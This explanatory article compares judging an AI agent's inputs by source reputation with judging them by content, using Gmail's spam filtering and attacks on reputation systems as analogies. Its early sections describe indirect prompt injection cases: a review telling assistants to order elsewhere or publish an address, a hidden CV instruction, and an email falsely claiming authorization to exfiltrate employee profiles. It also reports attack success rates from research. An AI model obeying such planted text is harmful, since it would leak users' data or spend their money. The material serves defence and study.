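# Judging an AI agent's inputs by source reputation or by content

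## What does it mean to trust an agent's input by its source or by its content?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as opening web pages or buying things, to carry out a user's task. As it works, it reads a lot of material that neither its user nor its developer wrote, including web pages, emails, customer reviews and results from other programs. Each of these inputs has a source, meaning the party or place whose name it carries, such as a domain, an account or a publisher. Because the agent acts on what it reads, its developers have to decide which inputs it should believe and which may affect what it does next.

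The source's record and the input itself are both evidence of whether an agent should trust the input. Email providers weigh both when they filter spam. An agent can go wrong in more ways than a spam filter, because it may spend money or send out private information based on what it reads on a page.

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to choose a heat pump for a small house and order it. The agent opens three pages. The first is a manufacturer's page listing the price, efficiency and noise level of one model. The second is a large online shop's page for the same model, with several hundred customer reviews. The third is an unknown blog whose author says they ran that model for two winters and advises against it because of the noise.

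### How outside text reaches the model

A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It writes a request, an ordinary program fetches the page, and the program appends the page's text to the conversation. The model then runs again on the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes this loop and the role label that each message carries: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. After the program has added three pages, the homeowner's two-line request is in the same conversation as several thousand words written by strangers.

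The labels exist to keep the two apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model is supposed to use tool output but never obey it. But the labels are only markers in a single stream of text. David C (2025) contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can pass a database its command and a customer's data separately, and the database engine will never execute the data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such boundary inside its prompt. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

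Ye and colleagues studied why a model would take a web page for its user when the label marks the page as tool output, and found that four openly available models were going by how the text sounded. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from a model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that state. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In all four models, the classifiers still gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88%, and the tool role never more than 20%.

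How strongly a model registers a planted command as the user's words also matters for its behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when this was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest. Ye and colleagues tested four mid-sized models and left larger ones to future work.

Training narrows the gap. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a small model trained to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developers, users and tool output. After this training, the model resisted planted instructions better on both benchmarks OpenAI tried. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture instead. Earlier tests by Zverev and colleagues had found no model that reliably separated instructions from data, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning solved the problem. ASIDE rotates the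 numerical representation of every data token, so a word is represented differently in an instruction than in a web page. Separation scores improved even without special safety training. David C's flat statement therefore fits the usual design of language models, but perhaps not every possible design.

### Hijacking the agent, or misinforming it

Indirect prompt injection is text that someone places in an input to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. It is called "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. On the heat-pump errand, a customer review might end by telling AI assistants to order from a different seller or publish the homeowner's address. Researchers have found planted instructions on live websites. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*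 (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch between three parties. The user sets the task and the agent consults an external source, which then steers the agent without any legitimate authority to do so.

An input can also do damage without containing any instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives two nearly identical sales pitches for a £100 airline ticket. In the first, the seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the second, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that looks for commands can catch only the first pitch. The agent should probably accept the second offer if the refund is real, but the user loses money if the seller is lying, and the wording is the same in both cases.

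Schlichtkrull tested how often models accept deceptive documents, using 60 scenarios he wrote with drafts from a language model. In each, a search had returned a deceptive document on a subject such as charity, finance or health, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Twelve of the nineteen models included at least 90% of the documents, and the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 45% when it also saw a sentence refuting the document, to 25% when it saw a critical note on the source, and to 6.7% when it saw both.

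Those drops probably overstate how well the remedy works. Schlichtkrull prepared the refutations and the notes knowing that every document was deceptive, and an agent on the open web has nobody to do this for it. The rates also cover only deceptive documents, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

False information can reach an agent without an attacker. *LaunderBench* (2026) opens with an agent that reports a town's founding date as "widely documented across multiple sources". Every page it read does give that date, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. A misprinted noise figure for a heat pump could spread across comparison sites in the same way. The agent would repeat the figure as accurate, and checking a second and third site would only make it more confident.

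A hijacked agent works for someone else, while a misinformed agent still works for its user but gets the facts wrong. Real attacks mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's follow-up on a staff restructuring. Partway through, it includes a statement that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and should submit the details to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing. The claim of authorization is worded as a fact, but it is false and misinforms the agent about who may give it orders.

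### Authority is not credibility

A source's credibility is how much reason there is to believe its statements. Its authority is its right to give the agent instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction between two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. Theoretical authority corresponds to credibility here, and only practical authority corresponds to authority as defined above.

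An agent should believe a respected newspaper's report that a heat-pump maker has recalled a model. If the same article told AI assistants to take out a subscription, the agent would have no more reason to obey than if the instruction appeared on an unknown blog. Conversely, the homeowner has authority over the agent but may know very little about heat pumps. If the homeowner is wrong about the size of unit the house needs, the agent should point that out, but the homeowner still decides which unit to buy.

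OpenAI and Anthropic both write this separation between credibility and authority into the rules for their models. OpenAI puts tool output in the bottom tier of its ranking, under the heading "No Authority", and wants the model to treat any instruction there as information. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, has the same rule and gives the example of an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them, but should take into account that the email contains them. Anthropic also asks Claude to place reasonable trust in a well-established programming tool and to be sceptical of unreliable websites, though neither has the authority to instruct it.

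Delegation complicates the question of authority. A programmer who asks an agent to add a feature usually wants it to follow the instructions in the project's own files, and OpenAI allows for this. The homeowner could likewise tell the agent to follow the manufacturer's sizing guide, which would give the guide's steps the homeowner's authority for that one purpose. In such cases the model has to consider how trustworthy the file is, so the source's standing again affects whether its instructions should be followed. In OpenAI's examples, a file in the project folder is more likely to be trustworthy than a stray one among the downloads, and a random web page should get no trust. The file's standing helps the model infer what the user meant to delegate, but it doesn't give the file's author a right to command the model.

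Models only partly discount statements marked as untrusted. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested four models by adding a statement that competed with the right answer, marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and stale. The trusted version lowered the right answer's score by 2.079 and the untrusted version by 1.098. The untrusted version should have had no effect on the decision, but it had about half the effect of the trusted one.

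*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. It also notes that people who study citation call a retrieved passage evidence, while security researchers call the same passage a source of "taint", meaning untrusted data whose spread they want to track. The first group is mostly concerned with credibility and the second with authority, so a defence that addresses one concern may do little about the other.

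### The evidence behind each judgement

Reputation is a score or listing that predicts a source's future behaviour from its record. The source needs an identity that lasts long enough to build a record, and there must be some assurance, checked through authentication, that the input really comes from that source. Reputation contains no information about the particular input, so a site with a ten-year clean record has the same reputation on the day someone plants a bad sentence there.

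A reputation also covers only recorded behaviour. An engineer who blogs as ericlaw and works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites, explains in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) that the service has no general list of trustworthy sites. Its closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or tech scams. Being on that list is not evidence that a site's product figures are right.

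An agent that has no record of a source can still judge it by its type. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) draws on Fogg and Tseng's earlier distinction between *presumed* credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a source, and *reputed* credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. Reputation, as used here, is close to reputed credibility. If nobody has rated a blog, the agent can use only presumed credibility.

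Content analysis judges an input by what it contains, using a set of rules, a trained classifier or another language model. It needs only the input, so it works on anonymous text and on sources the agent hasn't encountered before. It ignores the source's record, so the same words get the same verdict whoever published them. It is weak against plausible lies. OpenAI says that, for filters that screen an agent's inputs for attacks, detecting a well-made attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context it needs. Checking other pages for confirmation can supply some of that context, but each page is another input to judge.

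Whether an agent judges an input by its source or by its content, it can mistake a harmless input for a hostile one (a false positive) or a hostile input for a harmless one (a false negative). How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are hostile.

On the heat-pump errand, the manufacturer's page looks trustworthy by both source and content. The company has a long record under its own name, which is good reason to expect a real product and an honest checkout. That record is a weaker reason to believe the noise figure, since the company gains from a low one. Content analysis would find a table of specifications and nothing addressed to an AI system. It might catch a physically impossible efficiency figure, but not a noise level that is three decibels too low.

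The shop's page is harder to judge by source, because the shop earned the reputation but strangers wrote the reviews. Such reviews are user-generated content, meaning text posted by a site's visitors rather than its operator. *AI Injection Attacks* gives this as a reason why a list of "known good" sites would not protect an agent, since many of them carry comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere. Content analysis works better here because it can check each review separately and discard the one that gives orders to AI assistants. It would still let through a paid review that merely calls the pump wonderfully quiet.

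Reputation doesn't help an agent judge the blog. An agent that accepts only sources with a good record would skip the page. If the author's account is honest, that is a false positive, and the homeowner may end up with a noisy heat pump. Content analysis would probably accept the post, since it is specific, consistent and free of instructions. But a rival manufacturer could have published exactly the same post without ever running the heat pump.

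## How do email providers combine sender reputation with content analysis?

An email provider has to make the same decision about each incoming message that an agent has to make about each web page, and a large provider makes it many millions of times a day. The provider usually checks first which domain sent the message, then uses that domain's record to decide how closely to examine the content. Gmail is the best-documented case because several engineers who worked on it have described its filter publicly.

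### Tying a message to a domain

A sender can write any address in the From line of an email, and the text of the message may not show that the address is fake. In *Fighting phishing with eBay and PayPal*, Bradley Taylor (2008), then Gmail's "spam czar", admits that fake PayPal messages that try to get the reader's password often look very official and that Gmail can't always recognise them.

Providers check where a message came from. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving provider checks whether the message came from one of them. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and the provider verifies it with a public key that the domain's owner has published. Either check may confirm a domain other than the one in the From line, which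 the recipient sees. A third standard, DMARC, requires a domain confirmed by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From line, and lets the owner of the From domain tell providers what to do with mail that fails.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a domain and set up SPF and DKIM for it like anyone else. *Towards Sender Accountability on Email Infrastructure Using Sender Identity and Reputation Management* (Singaraju, 2009) reports a trial in which about 89% of the sender identities using SPF and DKIM were spammers. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a mailing-list summary of a paper by Taylor, gives Gmail's own figures from 2006, when it could authenticate about 40% of the spam it received and 74% of the good mail. Gmail reached these rates only by adding a "best guess" rule for domains that had not set up SPF, which checked whether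 the sending machine was a likely match for the domain.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 incoming messages were spam, close to what researchers estimated a few years later. Gmail would then have authenticated 360 spam messages and 74 good ones, so a message that passed would still have been spam about five times out of six. Authentication is useful because it gives the provider a reliable name under which to record a sender's reputation.

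### Gmail's score and its three routes

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, explains how Gmail tracked sender reputation. Each authenticated domain had a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of its mail that was not spam. Gmail based the score on how many times users had marked the domain's messages as spam or as not spam, and on how its filter had classified the domain's earlier messages.

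The score then determined how a message was handled. In Metro's example figures, mail from a domain scoring below 5 counted as spam and mail from a domain scoring above 80 counted as good. Mail from domains in between went to a statistical filter, though Metro notes that the paper did not specify which one. Metro also took the paper to mean that a user's own markings overrode the general score, giving each user a private allow-list and blocklist.

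Gmail could therefore treat identical messages differently. If a heat-pump manufacturer with a reputation score of 95 and a reseller with a score of 50 sent the same special offer, Gmail would accept the manufacturer's copy based on the sender's reputation and run only the reseller's copy through the statistical filter.

This arrangement saves work only if most domains have a clearly good or clearly bad record, and in 2006 they did. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes the relevant passage of Taylor's paper. Spammers' domains had scores clustered around zero, good domains had scores spread more loosely between 90 and 100, and a few domains fell in between. Many of the messages in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with careless habits. eBay, a bulk sender with careful habits, scored 98.2.

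The operator of box67.com, a much smaller service that handled mail for a few friends and family members, reported the same pattern in a 2019 mailing-list discussion, *A Zero Spam Mail System*. The service accepted 90% of its users' good mail based on the sending domain's reputation and passed everything else to SpamAssassin, a widely used content filter. The operator considered this a tenfold improvement over SpamAssassin alone, presumably because SpamAssassin could now misclassify only the remaining tenth of the good mail.

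Taylor argued that the domains at zero must really be spammers, because if users disagreed, they would take the messages out of the spam folder and the score would rise. But *The War Against Spam*, a later paper by Taylor and two colleagues at Google, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that a large number of users hardly ever look in the spam folder. A good domain that wrongly reached zero could therefore get stuck there. Gmail would file its mail as spam and count each filing as further evidence against it, and few people would see the messages and object.

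Legitimate bulk mail did go missing in those years. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports a survey whose organisers signed up for many lawful newsletters and counted how many never reached the inbox. Gmail wrongly filtered 2.97% of them, down from 44% one quarter earlier, and Microsoft's Hotmail filtered 18.2%. The survey can't show whether reputation or content analysis caused the errors. The swing from 44% to 3% in three months suggests that a single measurement of a provider's false positives is of little use.

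### How verdicts and scores change each other

Gmail uses sender reputation and content analysis to inform each other. Taylor and colleagues describe overlapping components: hand-written rules, rules inferred by machine learning, clustering and the reputation system. The other components use the reputation score as evidence, and the reputation system then updates the score using their classifications of messages and users' clicks.

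Suppose a new domain sends 200 messages and Gmail's filter classes 150 of them as spam based on their content. The domain's score is 25 before users have given any feedback, and its next message will start at a disadvantage even if the text is harmless. If users then mark many of the 150 messages as not spam, the score recovers. Hearn (2014) explains in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* that user reports carried much more weight than the filter's classifications because they allowed the system to correct itself.

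According to Mike Hearn, who worked on Gmail's abuse team for about four and a half years, the team didn't want to rely on wording alone and used text patterns only as a last resort, because they could block legitimate mail. One pattern made the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina disappear because the end of her first name and the start of her last name spell "Viagra".

Gmail later scored other features of a message besides the sending domain, such as the sending IP address and the domains its links lead to. If a message from an unknown IP address contained a link with a bad reputation, the address got a bad reputation too, and an address with a bad reputation could do the same to an unknown link. Reusing one link could therefore undo a spammer's efforts to avoid detection by changing the domain, wording and server. Hearn says links were especially useful because a spammer selling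 something has to get buyers to a working shop. The system treated the content of a message largely as a list of further sources, each with its own reputation.

Speed mattered as much as accuracy because Gmail could not judge a source with no record until it had let through some of that source's mail, so spammers tried to finish a campaign before the scores updated. Gmail's first reputation system recalculated scores in batches and took hours to settle. The team eventually replaced it with one that updated continuously, and Hearn thought that even three minutes would be too slow. Five years later, a Google engineer answered a question about how Gmail worked by recommending Taylor's paper. The filter still resembled the one Taylor described, though Long (2019), in *A Zero Spam Mail System*, says that it had become larger and closer to real time, kept reputations on many more features, and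 used machine learning for some edge cases.

These systems depend on labels, which are often wrong. Most of the evidence that a message is good comes from users not reporting it. Taylor and colleagues point out that when fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies may enter the training data as examples of good mail. To limit the damage, they used various rules of thumb to choose training messages.

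An agent's developer would find it even harder to get labels. Hearn's team defined spam as whatever users said it was, and a recipient can usually tell whether a message is unwanted. But the homeowner whose agent relied on a false noise figure might not discover the error until the heat pump was running, if ever, and would probably not trace it to a particular page.

An organisation that handles more mail can also judge more senders by reputation. Singaraju found in a dissertation that a small organisation could compute reputations for about 105,000 IP addresses in a year, while an email service provider collected them for 12 million. Singaraju proposes that organisations pool their records through a central authority, so that each can judge senders it has never dealt with.

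### Why recent mail must count for more

Suppose a small company has sent 1,000 messages to Gmail users, 970 of them good, so its score is 97. A thief then steals the company's password and sends 400 spam messages from its account. They pass SPF and DKIM because they come from the company's server. If Gmail correctly identifies all 400 as spam and adds them to a plain running total, the company has 970 good messages out of 1,400, and its score is still 69.

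With Metro's example thresholds, the first 213 spam messages would go straight to the inbox because the domain's score would still be above 80. The content filter would examine later messages until the thief had sent about 18,400. The score would then fall below 5, which is enough on its own to classify the domain as a spam source.

Missing labels make this worse. If Gmail recognised only half of the 400 messages as spam, the running total would be 1,170 good messages out of 1,400. The score would be 84, and the thief's mail would still go straight to the inbox.

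The remedy is to give old mail less weight. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, the pooled reputation system that became part of Singaraju's dissertation, use a weighted moving average:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × score of the latest batch

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. The table shows the stolen account's score under this formula, updated after every 100 messages.

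| Spam messages sent | Running total | Moving average, α = 0.9 | Moving average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 100 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 48.5 |
| 200 | 80.8 | 78.6 | 24.3 |
| 300 | 74.6 | 70.7 | 12.1 |
| 400 | 69.3 | 63.6 | 6.1 |

When α is 0.9, the moving average is hardly better than the running total. When α is 0.5, the content filter starts examining the thief's mail after the first 100 messages, and by the end the domain is close to being rejected outright. The first 100 still get through because the old score applies until the first update. Smaller batches would let fewer through, which is why Gmail's move to continuous updating mattered.

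A short memory also lets a bad score recover quickly. Once the company has changed its password, 300 good messages bring its score from 6 back to 88. That is fair to the company, but a spammer could restore a bad score in the same way. Singaraju and Kang wanted senders to earn a good score over many intervals and lose it within very few, and the dissertation contains a modified formula that rises gradually and falls fast. Hearn confirms that Gmail's scores were moving averages but doesn't give the weights.

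### Filtering without reading the message

*Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, by Hao, Syed and colleagues, tests how well a filter can work without content analysis. SNARE, built at Georgia Tech with the security company McAfee, judges a sender mainly by how and from where it sends. Its thirteen features include the time of day, the sender's network, how many other mail senders have nearby IP addresses, and the distance between sender and receiver. About 90% of the clearly legitimate messages had travelled 2,500 miles or less, while spam travelled further. Several of these features are available from the first packet of data a sender transmits, so SNARE can judge a sender that has no previous record.

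The researchers trained SNARE on two weeks of McAfee's logs from 2007, which covered about 25 million messages a day. It detected about 70% of spam at a false positive rate of about 0.2%. That rate fell to 0.14% when they added an allow-list of the networks that hosted the senders it most often misjudged. They judged that SNARE was about as accurate as the blocklists of the time and didn't require anyone to maintain a list by hand.

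SNARE is somewhat less independent of content than it looks. Hao and colleagues trained and tested it on senders labelled using McAfee's existing scores, and McAfee's system analysed message content. SNARE's accuracy therefore measures its agreement with a system that combined sender reputation with content analysis, and it would have learned some of that system's mistakes.

A second system, PRESTA, uses the history of blocklists. West, Aviv and colleagues, in *Mitigating Spam Using Spatio-Temporal Reputation*, noticed that a blocklist keeps no record of an address after removing it, although more than 45% of removed addresses were relisted before the study ended. PRESTA also counts old listings but gives them less weight over time. A current listing counts as 1, and one that has ended counts as 2^(−Δt/h), where Δt is the time since it ended and h is the half-life. PRESTA adds up these weights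 for a group of related addresses and divides by the size of the group.

With a half-life of ten days, for instance, a listing that ended ten days ago counts as 0.5. If a group of four addresses contains one such address, one that is currently listed and two with clean histories, the group's raw value is (1 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.375, where higher is worse. PRESTA calculates this value for the single address and for larger groupings such as its network, then combines the results with machine learning. An address that has never sent spam can therefore get a bad score because of its neighbours.

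West and colleagues tested PRESTA on five months of mail logs from the University of Pennsylvania in 2009. It identified up to half of the spam that blocklists had missed. Together, PRESTA and the blocklists caught an average of 93% of spam, with false-positive rates the researchers describe as low.

Both teams offered their systems as an early stage of filtering, because when most mail is spam, a filter that catches most of it still lets a lot through. If 90% of 100,000 messages were spam and SNARE's rates held, it would stop 63,000 spam messages and lose only about 20 good ones. The other 27,000 spam messages would get through alongside just under 10,000 good ones, so nearly three quarters of the remaining mail would be spam. PRESTA and blocklists together would let through 6,300 spam messages, or more than a third of the remaining mail. The provider would still have to analyze the content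 of that mail, though there would be far less of it.

### What providers require now

Since February 2024, Gmail has required senders to identify themselves, so it has to guess the sending domain less often. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who writes to a personal Gmail account to set up SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day must set up both, along with DMARC, and must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Salesforce, which sells email marketing software, lists Yahoo, Apple, Microsoft and Orange among the other providers that began announcing enforcement of such standards in 2024.

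Google tells senders to keep their spam rate, the share of messages that recipients report as spam, below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is about 15 complaints. The company with a score of 97 would have been well within Taylor's safe range in 2006, but if recipients had reported all 30 of its bad messages, its spam rate would have been ten times Google's current limit. According to OnVoard, a marketing software company, Yahoo also sets a limit and asks senders to join a programme that tells them about complaints.

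Google's rules for senders also cover content. Google warns that hiding text with formatting code may get a message marked as spam, and it says links should be visible and easy to understand. It also advises senders to use separate From addresses for receipts, promotions and account alerts, which presumably reduces the harm that complaints about promotions do to the receipts. The online shop in the heat-pump errand gives an agent no such separation between its own prices and its customers' reviews.

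Providers have also changed which sources they score. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, says that IP reputation now matters less for reaching the inbox than the reputation of domains and content. IPv6 addresses, the newer form of IP address, are so plentiful that a criminal can use each one once and then discard it.

For years Google showed bulk senders their reputation in a service called Postmaster Tools. Google's *Set up your Postmaster Tools account* defines four grades. Gmail almost always rejects mail from a "bad" sender or marks it as spam, and it is likely to mark mail from a "low" sender as spam. Mail from a "medium" sender mostly gets through unless the sender's spam increases noticeably. Gmail rarely marks mail from a "high" sender as spam. The "bad" and "high" grades resemble Taylor's outer routes, but neither guarantees how Gmail will treat a message.

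Google is now retiring those grades. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* explains that the display was slow to reflect changes in a sender's behaviour and could mislead because reputation is only one of many factors in delivery. Its replacement gives senders a verdict with a reason and a recommended action. Suped's *New Google Postmaster Tools Deliverability Analysis Feature Update* (2026) lists spam rate, compliance with the rules, delivery errors, volume and user feedback among the signals behind it.

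The change affects what senders can see, but Gmail apparently still scores them. Its guidelines still warn that spam reports lower a domain's reputation over time. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Google product manager Neil Kumaran lists characteristics of the IP address, domains, authentication and user input as signals, and says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. He gives no matching figure for good mail that Gmail wrongly blocks.

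### New and small senders

Reputation systems are hardest on new senders, who have not had time to build a record. Singaraju and Kang describe the difficulty of choosing a starting score for them. A high score lets a spammer with a new domain send freely until the score falls, while a low score leads providers to turn away honest newcomers, who then have no chance to build a record.

Accounts of how providers handle mail from unknown senders don't agree. Hearn says that a filter must let such mail through, because it can't learn about the senders otherwise. cPanel, a maker of software for web hosts, says that Gmail sends all of a new sender's messages to the spam folder until the sender's reputation improves. Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, describes two practices. Some providers limit how fast an unknown sender can deliver, which keeps the damage small while they find out more. Others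 put some of the mail in the spam folder and watch whether recipients go looking for it. cPanel's description fits the use of the spam folder, while the advice in Google's guidelines to start with a low volume and increase it slowly fits the limits on speed. Gmail may well treat some new senders differently from others.

An established sender's mail can also keep going to spam. Erik L (2010), the operator of a small internet provider, described a test on a mailing list for network engineers. Three messages went to a Gmail account from the same server, each with "testing5" as its subject and entire text. The one with a different domain in the From line reached the inbox. The two with the provider's own domain went to spam, even though the recipient had clicked "not spam" on the first before the second arrived. Three messages are very little evidence, but the content was identical, so the difference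 almost certainly came from the domain in the From line. According to a later message in the thread, competitors more than ten times as large, with invalid SPF records and no DKIM, had no such trouble.

Shared servers add to the problem. Google's guidelines say that any sender's activity on a shared IP address affects the reputation of every sender using it, and small businesses often can't afford their own address. Methods like PRESTA's extend this shared reputation to whole neighbourhoods of addresses.

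Google's people have answered such complaints in much the same way for nearly twenty years. The operator of box67.com recalls Taylor's advice as "just authenticate and behave yourself". When large American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, Buchheit, who created Gmail, responded in his 2007 post that a good reputation system could deliver wanted mail reliably without penalising non-profits, mailing lists or startups that couldn't pay. Under Google's current guidelines, Gmail accepts no allow-list requests from email providers. Recipients can mark a message as "not spam", and mail from anyone in their contacts is less likely to go to spam.

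This is a reasonable answer for a newcomer that expects to grow. Every sender earns a good score the same way, and if senders could pay to speed this up, spammers could too. It is a weaker answer for someone who will always send little. If one person complains about a batch of 100 messages, the complaint rate is 1%, more than three times Google's limit. Kumaran advises senders to check their standing in Postmaster Tools, but most of its dashboards show nothing until a domain sends a sizable amount of mail each day. In 2026 Google added a verdict for domains in this position, "Not enough outgoing email", which Iverson (2026) reproduces in a guide for senders. Google recommends that they keep sending at a steady rate.

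## How are reputation systems manipulated?

A good reputation gets mail into the inbox and brings customers to a shop, so people try to obtain one without earning it. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorts the attacks into five classes. Attackers can praise themselves falsely (self-promotion), spread false complaints about others (slander), escape a bad record (whitewashing), combine these methods in an organised group, or stop the system from working (denial of service). The survey is mainly about peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers deal directly with one another, but the same attacks work on customer reviews and web links.

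Hoffman and colleagues treat the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities, as a way of carrying out the other attacks. Their category of whitewashers includes members who build a good record and then abuse it. They have no separate class for reputation hijacking, in which the attacker uses a record that someone else earned.

Which attacks work depends on what feedback a reputation system counts. If it counts only praise, nobody can slander a rival, but honest users can't warn each other. If it counts only complaints, a newcomer has the same clean score as a member with ten good years, so members with bad records benefit from whitewashing, which means rejoining under a new identity. None of the systems in the survey defended against every attack.

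Denial of service is a particular risk for automated systems that have to decide quickly. An agent that looks up a shop's reputation before paying needs a rule for when the lookup fails. If the rule is to go ahead, a dishonest shop with a bad score can still get paid by making the reputation service unreachable for a few minutes.

### Sybil attacks

Gmail's sender scores relied heavily on users clicking "spam" or "not spam". Getting enough clicks takes many users, so accounts have to be free. Hearn says spammers could therefore sign up and mark their own mail as not spam, and that this was "not a theoretical problem". Suppose a spammer's domain has drawn 200 spam reports. The spammer opens 1,000 accounts, sends a message to each and marks every message as not spam. If only these votes counted, 1,000 of the domain's 1,200 votes would be good, giving it a score of 83. In the example figures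 for Gmail's early filter, mail with a score above 80 skipped the content filter.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer on a network can establish that two strangers are distinct parties. He assumed that every message arrives and nobody can jam the network, which favours the defender. But no authority verifies identities, and the computer knows the strangers only through their messages. Their only direct way to show that they are distinct is to perform a task together that neither could perform alone.

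Such a task could be a puzzle in which the checker sends each identity a random number y, and the identity has to find numbers x and z so that the hash of x, y and z (a fixed-length string computed from them) ends in a set number of binary zeros. The identity can only find them by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking the answer takes a single computation.

Douceur proved that puzzles of this kind limit false identities only under strict conditions. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so a machine with 100 times that power can pass as 100 participants. The checker also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles in turn and collect any number of identities.

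Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q colluding attackers can admit any number of fakes. Even a single weak machine can get several identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can approach separate groups of members under separate names. If there are 1,000 honest members and 50 must vouch for each newcomer, the machine can get 20 identities. A system built to tolerate a third of its identities being hostile would then tolerate only one hostile participant in sixty.

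Douceur concluded that large networks cannot meet these conditions and so need a trusted authority, though the authority may be implicit. For email, that authority is the domain name system, which SPF and DKIM depend on. It ensures that no two parties hold the same domain, but one person can buy as many domains as they can afford. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, and points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure one certificate per person. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

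Most services settle for making identities cost something, and the black-market price roughly measures how well this works. In 2014, Hearn pointed to a Russian shop that sold 1,000 Hotmail accounts for $10 and 1,000 Gmail accounts for about $100. The Gmail price had been about $25 when Hearn's team began filtering sign-ups, so the 1,000 false votes above had become about four times as expensive. One of the team's methods was to put randomly generated, encrypted programs in the sign-up page to detect automated scripts.

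The price of an account also depends on demand. Gmail accounts were especially useful to spammers because other providers couldn't block a sender as large as Google. This could explain part of the price gap between Gmail and Hotmail. The fourfold rise in Gmail's price is better evidence that the defences worked. Hearn thought it would be hard to push the price much higher, because large websites rely on phone verification, and at that price it becomes profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk and use up their numbers.

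### False praise and link farms

Small companies have sold "reputation boosting" to sellers on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, and other websites sell YouTube views. One defence is to accept ratings only from people who have completed a transaction. Hoffman and colleagues note that colluders can evade this by trading with each other, which lets them build up positive ratings from real transactions faster than honest members can. Researchers observed this pattern in Maze, a file-sharing network. On the heat-pump errand, an accomplice could order the pump, leave five stars and get the money back from the seller privately. The review would then cost them the shop's commission and perhaps delivery, so requiring a purchase is still better than letting anyone post a review for free.

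A system can also look for groups whose members deal almost exclusively with each other. Finding a fully connected group of a given size in a network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so real systems use rules of thumb. Colluders can make themselves harder to find by also dealing honestly with outsiders.

There is little evidence on how much positive reviews help sellers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of online auctions in which negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some products, while positive comments had no clear effect. Neither study measured the effect of fake reviews specifically. Some sellers evidently cared a good deal about avoiding criticism. After a mix-up, one eBay seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked the buyer not to leave a negative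 comment. When sellers pay buyers to withhold criticism, the remaining reviews can mislead an agent even if they are all honest.

Stars and download counts on code repositories and agent add-ons have the same weakness. If anyone with an account can give a star, faking one should take little more than creating an account. Download counts may be even easier to inflate, since a script can fetch the same file repeatedly. An agent that picks the more popular of two add-ons relies on whatever the site does to prevent fake stars and downloads.

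On the web, a link works as a kind of praise. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search ranking, scores a page by how often an imaginary surfer would land on it. The surfer usually follows a link from the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page. Spammers exploit the jumps by building link farms, large sets of pages that exist only to link to a page the spammers want to promote.

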